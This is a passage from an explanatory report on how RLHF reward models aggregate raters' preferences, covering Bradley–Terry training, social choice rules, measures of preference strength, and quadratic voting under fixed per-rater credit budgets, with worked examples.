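# Budget-constrained human feedback and the social choice properties of reward aggregation

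## From raters' comparisons to a reward model, and what a budget changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, the developer fits a numerical score to their choices, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Usually, a rater can label any number of comparisons without giving anything up, and a label counts the same whether the rater hardly cares or has a great deal at stake. Under budget-constrained human feedback, each rater instead receives a fixed number of credits, which can be used only to buy votes, and has to decide which questions to spend them on.

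### From a comparison to a trained model

A developer starts from a model that has learned to predict text and, in most cases, to imitate sample answers that people wrote. Raters then see two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public data set of feedback on several models' answers. The prompt was a question about who was president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. One comparison consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

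From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers often build it by taking a language model, removing its last layer and adding one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers response y to response z is

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

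Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, with y⁺ for the preferred response in each comparison, y⁻ for the rejected one, and the sum running over all comparisons:

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])).

A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum when the preferred response already scores much higher than the other. It adds 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and roughly the size of the gap when the preferred response scores much lower. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the sum.

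The best-known early use of this method was InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model limits how far it can exploit flaws in the score. If that training worked perfectly, the result would have a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

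π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and β sets how strongly the reward moves π away from π₀. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

The recipe is still in use. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings cut down to a chosen and a rejected answer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI models now supply labels too, and that outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest systems.

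### Estimating a reward, or deciding between raters

Accounts of RLHF usually present reward modelling as estimation. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe it as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out the assumptions behind this view, including that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. That assumption is reasonable for the question about the president of South Africa, which had a correct answer. A rater who picked Zuma would have made a mistake, and other raters' labels ought to outweigh it.

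Raters often disagree about which response is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, reported significant disagreement "even between labelers who have a similar understanding of the task". The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, but to save money, most comparisons went to a single contractor each, so the data cannot show which prompts divided them. Preferences differ more among the wider public. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context.

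Suppose five raters compare a cautious answer to a medical question with a blunt one, and three prefer the blunt one. If the reward model can score the two answers freely, the loss is smallest where σ(gap) = 3/5, which gives the blunt answer a lead of log(3/2), or about 0.41 points. The lead would be the same if all five raters were unsure of a fact and three happened to guess the same way. Policy training can then widen the lead. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, β = 1 produces odds of 3 to 2 for the blunt answer, while β = 5 produces odds of about 7.6 to 1, so the blunt answer appears 88 percent of the time. In effect, the raters took part in a vote that two of them lost, though nobody told them it was a vote.

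Halpern and colleagues also conclude that when raters really disagree, reward modelling is a form of preference aggregation and settles trade-offs between their values. Liu and colleagues, writing as statisticians, come close to the same conclusion. They say the central difficulty is choosing what to estimate, and they list as candidates an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate. More data would make any of these estimates more precise, but would not determine which one to choose.

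A reasonable objection to treating raters as voters is that they may only be applying the designers' judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under "evidence", they provide information about a fact or about what their community thinks. Under "authority", their choices carry weight because of whom they represent, as in a small legislature. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, their disagreements are noise, and a majority label is a sensible way to remove it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the extension group, with good reason, since Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

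A budget of influence would be pointless there, because a contractor guessing what OpenAI wants has no personal stake to weigh, and neither does a rater checking a fact. A budget starts to make sense when a developer wants to learn what a population prefers, or intends to let raters decide. On Coyne's account, letting raters decide requires a random or representative pool and the developer's consent to their authority. InstructGPT's contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, were not such a pool. According to Anthropic's system card, post-training aims for the values in the company's constitution for Claude, which also limits the role of a rater's own wishes. So budgets suit a use of human feedback that some developers may want, but they are a poor fit for much of the rating work developers now pay for.

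### The proposal to use social choice theory

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make the collective decision openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. They ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how a developer should combine it. Combining feedback calls for a voting rule, a procedure that turns everyone's ballots into a winner or a ranking.

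The choice of voting rule can determine the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues show this with an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
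- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head majorities. These run in a circle here, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule drops the narrowest of the three, A over B, and B wins.

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, explains why nobody has found a rule that avoids all such trouble. With three or more options, a dictatorship is the only rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options solely by how voters rank those two. Standard reward-model training also has a voting rule built into it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses as the Borda count does.

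Conitzer and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, which replaces a hidden aggregation rule with an explicit aggregation step. In one version, a jury of raters ranks the responses to a prompt, and the developer merges their rankings using a chosen rule before training the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates ratings for a representative sample of the people the system affects and uses a formula to combine these ratings into the reward. Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a variant without reinforcement learning, in which a simulated vote picks a winning response and the developer trains the language model on it.

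The proposal leaves the choice of rule open. Each of these versions combines raters' input one prompt at a time, and a rater who weighs in on one prompt has no less say on the next. Under a per-person budget, a rater who used more influence on one prompt would have less left for the others.

### Five raters and three questions

In a small example, five raters consider three changes to an assistant's behaviour: more caution in medical answers, shorter answers, and a warmer tone. A rater's utility from a change is a number for how much that rater gains if the developer adopts it, negative for a loss. Social welfare is the sum or average of the raters' utilities. The two minority raters might have a chronic illness and rely on warnings about their medicines, while the three majority raters find the warnings a mild nuisance.

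| Proposed change | Each of three majority raters | Each of two minority raters | Head count, for–against | Sum of utilities | Sum with only one minority rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical caution | −1 | +6 | 2–3 | +9 | +3 |
| Answer length | +2 | −2 | 3–2 | +2 | +4 |
| Tone | +2 | +3 | 5–0 | +12 | +9 |

The head count and the sum give the same result on length and tone, but not on medical caution. The majority defeats that change by 3 to 2, although the majority would lose 3 points in total from it and the minority would gain 12. With a single minority rater, the head count is 3 to 1 and the sum is still positive, at +3. If every rater always picks the side they gain from, the Bradley–Terry fit follows the head count, putting caution behind by 0.41 points with two minority raters and by log 3, about 1.10, with one.

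The labels would be the same whether each of the two minority raters gained 60 points from medical caution or only 1. The majority's win would greatly reduce total welfare if the gain were 60, but it would be the better outcome if the gain were 1, because the gains and losses from caution would then sum to −1. Caution would break even if the two minority raters gained 1.5 points each, or if one alone gained 3.

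Adding up utilities is debatable because it assumes that a point means the same for every rater and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Halpern and colleagues give a case in which the second assumption matters. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher on Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them.

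### Money, information and influence

Research on RLHF often uses the word "budget", nearly always for the developer's money. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project with fewer than 20 annotators, each labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled example and one to two cents for a synthetic one. It then compared the two at equal spending by win rate, the share of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Synthetic data brought models to high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data on helpfulness overtook the synthetic peak only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. The win rate measures quality by one standard and does not show whose preferences prevailed.

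Other work tries to get more from the same budget. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, paired responses as in a Swiss chess tournament and found that this beat random pairing when the annotation budget was tight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. Its method assigns a limited amount of human feedback to selected comparisons, leaves the rest to AI labels, and evaluates the allocation by social welfare across different personas. The developer still controls the budget and decides how to allocate it. In the example above, a larger budget would not change the result for medical caution. With 5,000 raters in the same proportions, 60 percent would still vote against it, though the developer would have a more precise estimate of that share.

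Information is also scarce, because a rater's labels reveal only part of what the rater wants. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that when each rater makes a single comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Better questions could therefore reveal the minority's +6 if people answer honestly, but a rater who wants to win can claim +60 instead without penalty.

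A per-person budget deliberately makes influence scarce, which costs the developer nothing. Every rater gets the same number of credits for the whole list of questions, so credits spent on medical caution can't be spent on length or tone. In quadratic voting, the best-known scheme of this kind, casting v votes on a question costs v² credits. In the example, a minority rater has a reason to put most of the credits on medical caution, and a majority rater to save them for answer length. Doubling everyone's credits doesn't change any rater's share of the influence, unlike doubling the money for labels, which buys more labels.

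Budgeted voting would raise labelling costs, because it works only if the same people face several questions together and several people vote on each question. InstructGPT's data don't meet these conditions, since most comparisons had only one contractor each. Putting five raters on every comparison would multiply the labelling cost by about five, so a developer who wanted budgeted votes would probably have to collect them on a short list of contested questions and leave the rest as they are.

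## Strength of preference: what comparisons leave out and how to measure it

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, meaning they record which of two responses a rater prefers but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also records the strength of that preference. A developer needs this information to judge whether a better response to one prompt is worth a worse response to another for the same person, and to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Most research on measuring strength deals with trade-offs within one person's preferences, and its results don't automatically carry over to a group.

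### Two prompts are enough to defeat ordinal labels

Fine-tuning changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, improving some and worsening others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss. Whitfill and Slocum then proved that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the available model that a person likes best.

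To prove this, suppose models A and B answer every prompt identically except for a question about a medicine, where A's answer is better, and a request for a short letter, where B's is better. Two people agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medicine question and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the letter and prefers B. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm that uses only labels must return the same model for both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the two people would also agree on every other pair of responses.

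This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinal training picks the wrong model in practice. It also applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A person could show which model they prefer by comparing A and B as whole models, although Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to do that for two real chatbots. Choices between gambles would also work in principle. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed improvement to the letter and a 1 percent chance of the better medical answer values the medical answer a hundred times as much, if they weigh gains by their probability.

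The two people in the proof are possible versions of the one person whose preferences the developer is trying to learn. Whitfill and Slocum note that they have a single preference in mind, the developer's own, and are not solving a social choice problem. So their theorem doesn't cover how to combine five raters who disagree, which would remain a problem even if the developer knew every rater's trade-offs exactly. For groups, Halpern and colleagues use distortion to measure the welfare lost by not knowing the strength of preferences. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a rule achieves.

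### Inferring strength from how often people choose

The Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate numerical gaps between responses from plain comparisons. The more consistently a person picks the same response, the larger the estimated gap. If the choices of the two people in the proof varied exactly as the model assumes, we could infer from the frequencies how much each improvement meant to them. But each of them always picks the same response from a given pair.

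The method fails when choices are nearly certain. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response with an obvious spelling mistake to one with dangerous medical advice. Each loses almost every time to a version without the fault, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two corrections about the same value. Even if people did choose as the model assumes, large gaps in value would be hard to measure. At a gap of six points, a rater picks the worse response about once in 400 comparisons, and a developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to measure that gap as precisely as one near zero. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved more generally, in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, that for linear reward functions the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

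Preference data sets rarely allow such a measurement because most contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. The reward model has to estimate the choice frequency from similar pairs. Raters also differ in how consistently they choose. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a consistency parameter, which multiplies the reward gap inside the formula. Doubling a rater's consistency parameter and halving all of that rater's reward gaps leaves every choice probability unchanged. A rater who chooses very consistently may therefore have strong preferences or may just be careful.

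In the running example, the result for medical caution depends on these details. Each majority rater loses 1 point from medical caution, and each minority rater gains 6.

| Medical caution | Two minority raters | One minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | +9 | +3 |
| Expected share of labels for caution, noisy Bradley–Terry choices | 56% | 45% |
| Share of labels for caution, noise-free choices | 40% | 25% |

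With noisy choices, a majority rater labels caution as better 27 percent of the time, despite losing a point from it, and a minority rater does so 99.75 percent of the time. Caution then gets an expected 2.8 of five raters' labels, or 56 percent, so the reward model ranks it higher, as the sum of utilities does. With one minority rater, the share is 45 percent and caution loses, although the sum is still positive. A larger gain for that rater would not change this result, because the rater already chooses caution almost every time.

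The success with two minority raters is also fragile, because it depends on the majority choosing inconsistently. If all five raters chose twice as consistently, caution's share would fall to 47 percent, and if they were perfectly consistent, to 40 percent. Training the raters to work more carefully would therefore reverse the outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

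Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers directly how strong their preferences are. For each pair of responses, a labeler states a willingness to pay, or the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists have long used such questions to value goods. Money has an advantage over a five-point scale because $5 is five times $1, while nobody knows whether a rating of 5 means five times as much as a rating of 1.

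Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, created the CardinalPrefs data set by giving over 25,000 such judgements on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. Several of them also labeled a small separate set, and agreed about 67 percent of the time. Each pair in the training data has only one labeler, so researchers cannot use that data to study how people with different stakes divide on a question.

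To train a reward model on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. If w is the stated value of moving from response y to response y′, training minimises

Loss = Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

Training uses a squared error to move the gap between two responses' scores towards the amount stated in each judgement, so a correction worth $10 ends up with ten times the gap of a correction worth $1. Maximising this reward provably gives the person's most preferred model, provided the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt and the amounts match the person's true utilities. A version for DPO applies the same squared error to the scores implied by the policy.

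If several raters judge the same pair, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of their amounts. For medical caution with two minority raters, that average is (3 × (−1) + 2 × 6) / 5 = 9 / 5 = 1.8 points. If raters gave honest amounts in a common unit, a reward model would therefore estimate average welfare instead of vote shares. Both conditions are hard to meet, and CardinalPrefs doesn't test them.

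The paper is inconsistent about whether labelers had a budget. A figure caption describes the amounts as coming "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts", but according to the appendix, labelers typed a number for each pair, paid nothing and had no total to stay within. For part of the data, they gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it, instead of using money. In their conclusion, Whitfill and Slocum list willingness to pay with a fixed budget as future work. CardinalPrefs is therefore evidence about unbudgeted cardinal feedback, not a trial of budget-constrained voting.

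Whitfill and Slocum defend the hypothetical payments by citing research in which real and hypothetical payments gave broadly similar answers. That research covered ordinary goods, and it is unclear how well it applies to slightly better chatbot replies. Labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses discourage careless work but also give labelers a reason to guess what others would say, which would be a problem in a study of how much each person cares.

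Two checks suggest that the amounts still carry some information. A model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with a squared error 56 percent lower than a model trained on the same comparisons without amounts. The distribution of amounts also had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That inference is weak because Bradley–Terry describes how choices on one pair would vary and does not restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs.

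### Three experiments with stated amounts

The most direct test used models so simple that a labeler could judge them whole. Two models differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the responses to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO and DPO trained on the amounts each chose a mixture of the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted a choice as optimal if it put more weight on the model the labeler preferred. Training on amounts succeeded in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, against 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the amounts led to an optimal choice 92 percent of the time and plain comparisons 33 percent. (These figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as optimal for a labeler who is indifferent.)

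This is good evidence that people can state amounts that match their own trade-offs. But plain comparisons usually sufficed, at least for models that differed on three prompts. The advantage could also look larger than it is, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

A second experiment replaced the human labelers with an existing reward model. Ordinary DPO learned only which response scored higher, while the cardinal version learned the exact difference in scores. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The cardinal version reached a 50 percent higher mean reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Most of its advantage came from pairs with large score differences. The experiment shows how useful perfect measurements of preference strength would be, but human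 raters can't provide measurements that precise.

The third experiment applied the same training to the human judgements in CardinalPrefs. Some of its measures weight each test pair by importance, using either the stated amount or a rating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model also classified improvements as substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
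| Preferred response, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Ordinary DPO wins clearly on style, which fits the theory, because a model that gives up small improvements to get large ones should lose on matters people care little about. But the cardinal version's gains elsewhere are small, the table has no error bars, and on unweighted pairs both methods are barely better than guessing. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Whitfill and Slocum weakened it, the score weighted by stated amounts was 75.6 percent for the cardinal version and 47.2 percent for ordinary DPO. When they strengthened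 it, both methods fell far below 50 percent. So the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size.

### Scales with more points

A cheaper way to measure strength of preference is to let raters say "slightly better" or "much better". Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that major open RLHF projects usually collect such graded labels but reduce them to a win, a loss or a tie before training the reward model.

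Kagrecha and colleagues studied what finer scales make possible. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then merged the scores to make 5-point and binary versions. They tried to predict how one half of the group would answer from the answers of a few people in the other half. Plain averaging used the distribution of those answers, adjusted towards a typical one. A small neural network learned how each person's scores related to everyone else's. For example, it could learn that a low score from a habitually harsh rater means less than a low score from a generous one.

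The network matched plain averaging with 44 percent fewer raters on the 5-point scale and 54 percent fewer on the 11-point scale. With binary answers, it needed about 17 raters, compared with 18 for averaging. These figures compare the two methods on the same scale, so they don't show how many fewer raters a 5-point scale needs than a binary one. With losses closer to those used for reward models, the savings were 29 and 36 percent. The network also needs extra answers for training. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that in a project with 10,000 questions and a 5-point scale, the total number of scores would fall by about 20 percent.

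Developers who keep the grades have mostly chosen numbers for them by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a score gap larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on whether the label was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". The makers of HelpSteer2, a public preference data set, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing justifies these particular numbers, and learn them from the data instead. Their method divides the line of possible reward gaps into seven intervals, one for each label from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". If s is the reward gap, the chance of a given label is

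P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s),

and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. On a standard test of reward models this led to 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry training, a reduction of 35 percent. The advantage over hand-picked margins was less consistent, and in some runs the margins did as well or better. On held-out pairs the method predicted the exact label 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time.

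The labels are noisy, especially the weak ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Preferences marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better". A grade of "much better" therefore seems to reflect confidence as well as strength. People can be confident in a weak preference, as with the spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example, which is obvious but hardly matters.

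Adding points to a scale doesn't guarantee that raters will use them. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, over 85 percent of ratings on a five-point scale were a 1 or a 5. Scoring can also take more effort than comparing. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), 100 people did either a scoring or a comparing version of several tasks. Scoring was usually much slower, and it was often less accurate even after the researchers converted the scores into comparisons.

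In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), raters scored responses on a slider from 1 to 100, and it took about nine raters to get a fairly reliable average for a response. A single rater's score had a reliability of only 0.24 for written responses, where 1 means perfect agreement. But not all of this disagreement is error. If two raters have different stakes in medical caution, their scores should differ, and averaging over nine people would hide the difference that a budgeted vote is meant to reveal.

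### Response time and agreement as substitutes

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so a rater's decision time could indicate its strength without an extra question. Sawarni and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and builds up faster when the reward gap between the options is larger. In the simplest version, with choices coded as +1 or −1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. In theory, this makes it possible to measure strength even when raters almost always choose the same option. When the gap doubles from 3 to 6 in the model's units, the chance of choosing the better option rises only from 99.75 percent to almost 100, but the average decision time halves.

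Real response times also depend on reading speed, text length and interruptions. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to limit these influences by comparing times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those made by one person. Their method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger reward gaps. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

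Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of strength on MultiPref, a data set with 227 crowdworkers and four labels per comparison. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included answering several other questions about each pair. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on a reward-model test by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

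Agreement helps predict which response most people will prefer, but it only reflects how one-sided the vote was, so it is a poor measure of strength when people's interests conflict. The five raters split 3 to 2 on medical caution, which counts as weak evidence, although it is the question with the most at stake for anyone. They all agree on tone, which would count as the strongest preference even though nobody gains more than 3 points from it. A developer who used agreement to measure strength would give extra weight to large majorities.

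### Comparing one person's points with another's

Even a perfect measurement of how strongly each rater prefers one model to another would not show how to compare those strengths between raters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number never changes which model that person prefers, so no set of that person's choices can determine the number. The number doesn't matter for a single person, but when utilities are summed over several people, doubling one person's utilities can change which model has the higher total.

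Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing comparisons of well-being between people is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem, which assumes that a voting rule uses only rankings. A rating scale doesn't supply these comparisons by itself. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (2023) reviews evidence that people use scales differently and that one person's use drifts over time. Scores also depend on the setting. Broukhim and colleagues' raters scored the response they declared better an average of 42 points higher than the other when they read the responses, but only 28 points higher when they heard the same words spoken.

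Statistical corrections can remove some of these differences. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates how strongly each rater's scores respond to a change in the reward model's score, and how high that rater's scores are in general. It pulls the estimates for raters with few ratings toward the average. On PRISM, where people score answers from 0 to 100, this predicted held-out scores with 8.6 percent less error than using one conversion for all 1,394 raters. Demographic groups explained almost none of the variation between raters. The correction is valuable for predicting scores but ambiguous for comparing stakes, because a rater whose scores vary widely may like big numbers or may really care more, and the correction removes the difference in either case.

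Reference examples have the same limit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts in Chinese painting saw sample pictures for each level of a five-point scale before scoring others. The samples help experts give a "4" to paintings of the same quality, but they don't establish that a one-point improvement matters equally to two people. Money doesn't provide a common unit either, because a wealthy rater may offer $10 where a poor rater offers $2, even if the poor rater cares more.

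Dividing by each person's typical amount, as Whitfill and Slocum do, removes differences in wealth and in the tendency to name large numbers. It also assumes something about how much each person's stakes should count. The table below shows how four ways of setting the unit would affect medical caution, using the raters' utilities for caution, answer length and tone.

| How the developer sets the unit | Caution, each majority rater | Caution, each minority rater | Sum with two minority raters | Sum with one |
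|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points as given | −1 | +6 | +9 | +3 |
| The warmer tone counts as 1 for everyone | −0.50 | +2.00 | +2.50 | +0.50 |
| Divide by each rater's standard deviation | −0.58 | +1.48 | +1.24 | −0.25 |
| Give everyone the same total across the three questions | −0.20 | +0.55 | +0.49 | −0.05 |

With two minority raters, caution wins under all four units. With one, it wins under two and loses under the other two. We can't tell from the ratings which unit is right. The minority rater's numbers may be large because the warnings prevent real harm, or because that rater just uses large numbers. They should be shrunk only in the second case.

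An unbudgeted scale also lets raters exaggerate without giving anything up. If one of the two minority raters claimed +60 for caution instead of +6, the average of the five amounts would rise from 1.8 to 12.6, and the majority could respond with large negative numbers. Fixed end points limit the exaggeration, but if all five raters choose an end point to try to win, the result is again a head count, which the majority wins 3 to 2.

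The last row of the table is closest to a fixed budget, which curbs exaggeration by holding everyone to the same total. But equal totals don't reveal how much each person has at stake, and they disadvantage anyone who has more at stake than others across all the questions.

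## How a fixed budget with quadratic prices works

Quadratic voting began as a way to buy votes with money. On a yes-or-no question, a voter who wants v votes, for or against, pays v² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. The fixed-budget version keeps these prices but replaces the dollars with credits, and this change affects which proposals win.

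### Why the price is a square

Suppose a voter gains u dollars' worth of benefit if a proposal passes, with u negative for a loss. The voter also has an estimate p of the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, called pivotality. Casting v votes is then worth p·u·v and costs v², for a net gain of

p·u·v − v².

An extra vote is always worth p·u, but its cost, 2v, rises with the number of votes already bought. The voter stops buying when the two are equal, at

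v = p·u / 2.

If all voters share the same p, their votes add up to p/2 times the sum of their utilities. The total then has the same sign as the sum of utilities, so the proposal passes exactly when it would raise social welfare.

In the running example, let the points be dollars and p be 0.1. Each of the three majority raters loses 1 from medical caution and pays 0.25 cents for 0.05 votes against it. Each minority rater gains 6 and pays 9 cents for 0.3 votes in favor. Caution wins by 0.45 votes with two minority raters and by 0.15 with one, in line with the sums of +9 and +3.

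Under other prices, votes are not proportional to u. If v votes cost v^a, the same calculation shows that votes are proportional to u^(1/(a − 1)). The table compares a voter with a stake of 6 to one with a stake of 1.

| Price of v votes | Votes are proportional to | Votes bought at a stake of 6 for each vote bought at a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.1 | u^10 | about 60 million |
| v^1.5 | u² | 36 |
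| v² | u | 6 |
| v³ | √u | 2.4 |
| v^11 | u^0.1 | 1.2 |

With cubic prices, a lone minority rater would lose to the three majority raters by 2.4 to 3, although caution would raise total welfare. With the price v^1.5, one person who gains 6 would outvote seven people who lose 1 each, by 36 to 7, although total welfare would fall. Lalley and Weyl (2018) write in *Quadratic Voting* that a nearly linear price lets the most intense voter dictate the result, while a very steep one leads back to one person, one vote. They proved that, among smooth, symmetric prices that rise ever more steeply, only quadratic ones give the vote total the right sign for every group size, every set of utilities and every shared p. This is because only a quadratic price has a slope proportional to the number of votes.

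### Earlier versions of the idea

The quadratic price can also be derived from a principle that William Vickrey applied to auctions in 1961: people should pay the cost that their choices impose on others. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace quadratic voting to this principle in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*. A voter who adds an amount X to one side changes the result only if the other voters together favor the other side by less than X. The harm to them is then the size of that margin. If all margins between 0 and X are equally likely, the expected harm is the area of a triangle, which is proportional to X². A quadratic price therefore charges voters roughly in proportion to the expected harm from their votes.

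*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) credits Theodore Groves and John Ledyard with first suggesting quadratic prices for collective decisions. Their 1977 scheme set the level of a public good among people who know one another's preferences. Around 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that only a quadratic price works, using points instead of money. *Quadratic voting and the public good*, by Posner and Weyl, names both papers as forerunners of Weyl's 2012 proposal, which applied quadratic prices to yes-or-no votes paid for in money. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently proposed a similar scheme, but its organiser has to know the number of voters and how widely their preferences vary.

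### What Lalley and Weyl proved about large groups

The derivation above assumed that every voter has the same pivotality, p. In an actual vote, p depends on what everyone else does and on how many votes the voter is already casting. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl dropped this assumption and studied equilibria, in which no voter could do better by buying a different number of votes. In their model, N people decide one yes-or-no question. Each knows their own utility and the distribution that everyone's utilities are drawn from, but not the other voters' utilities.

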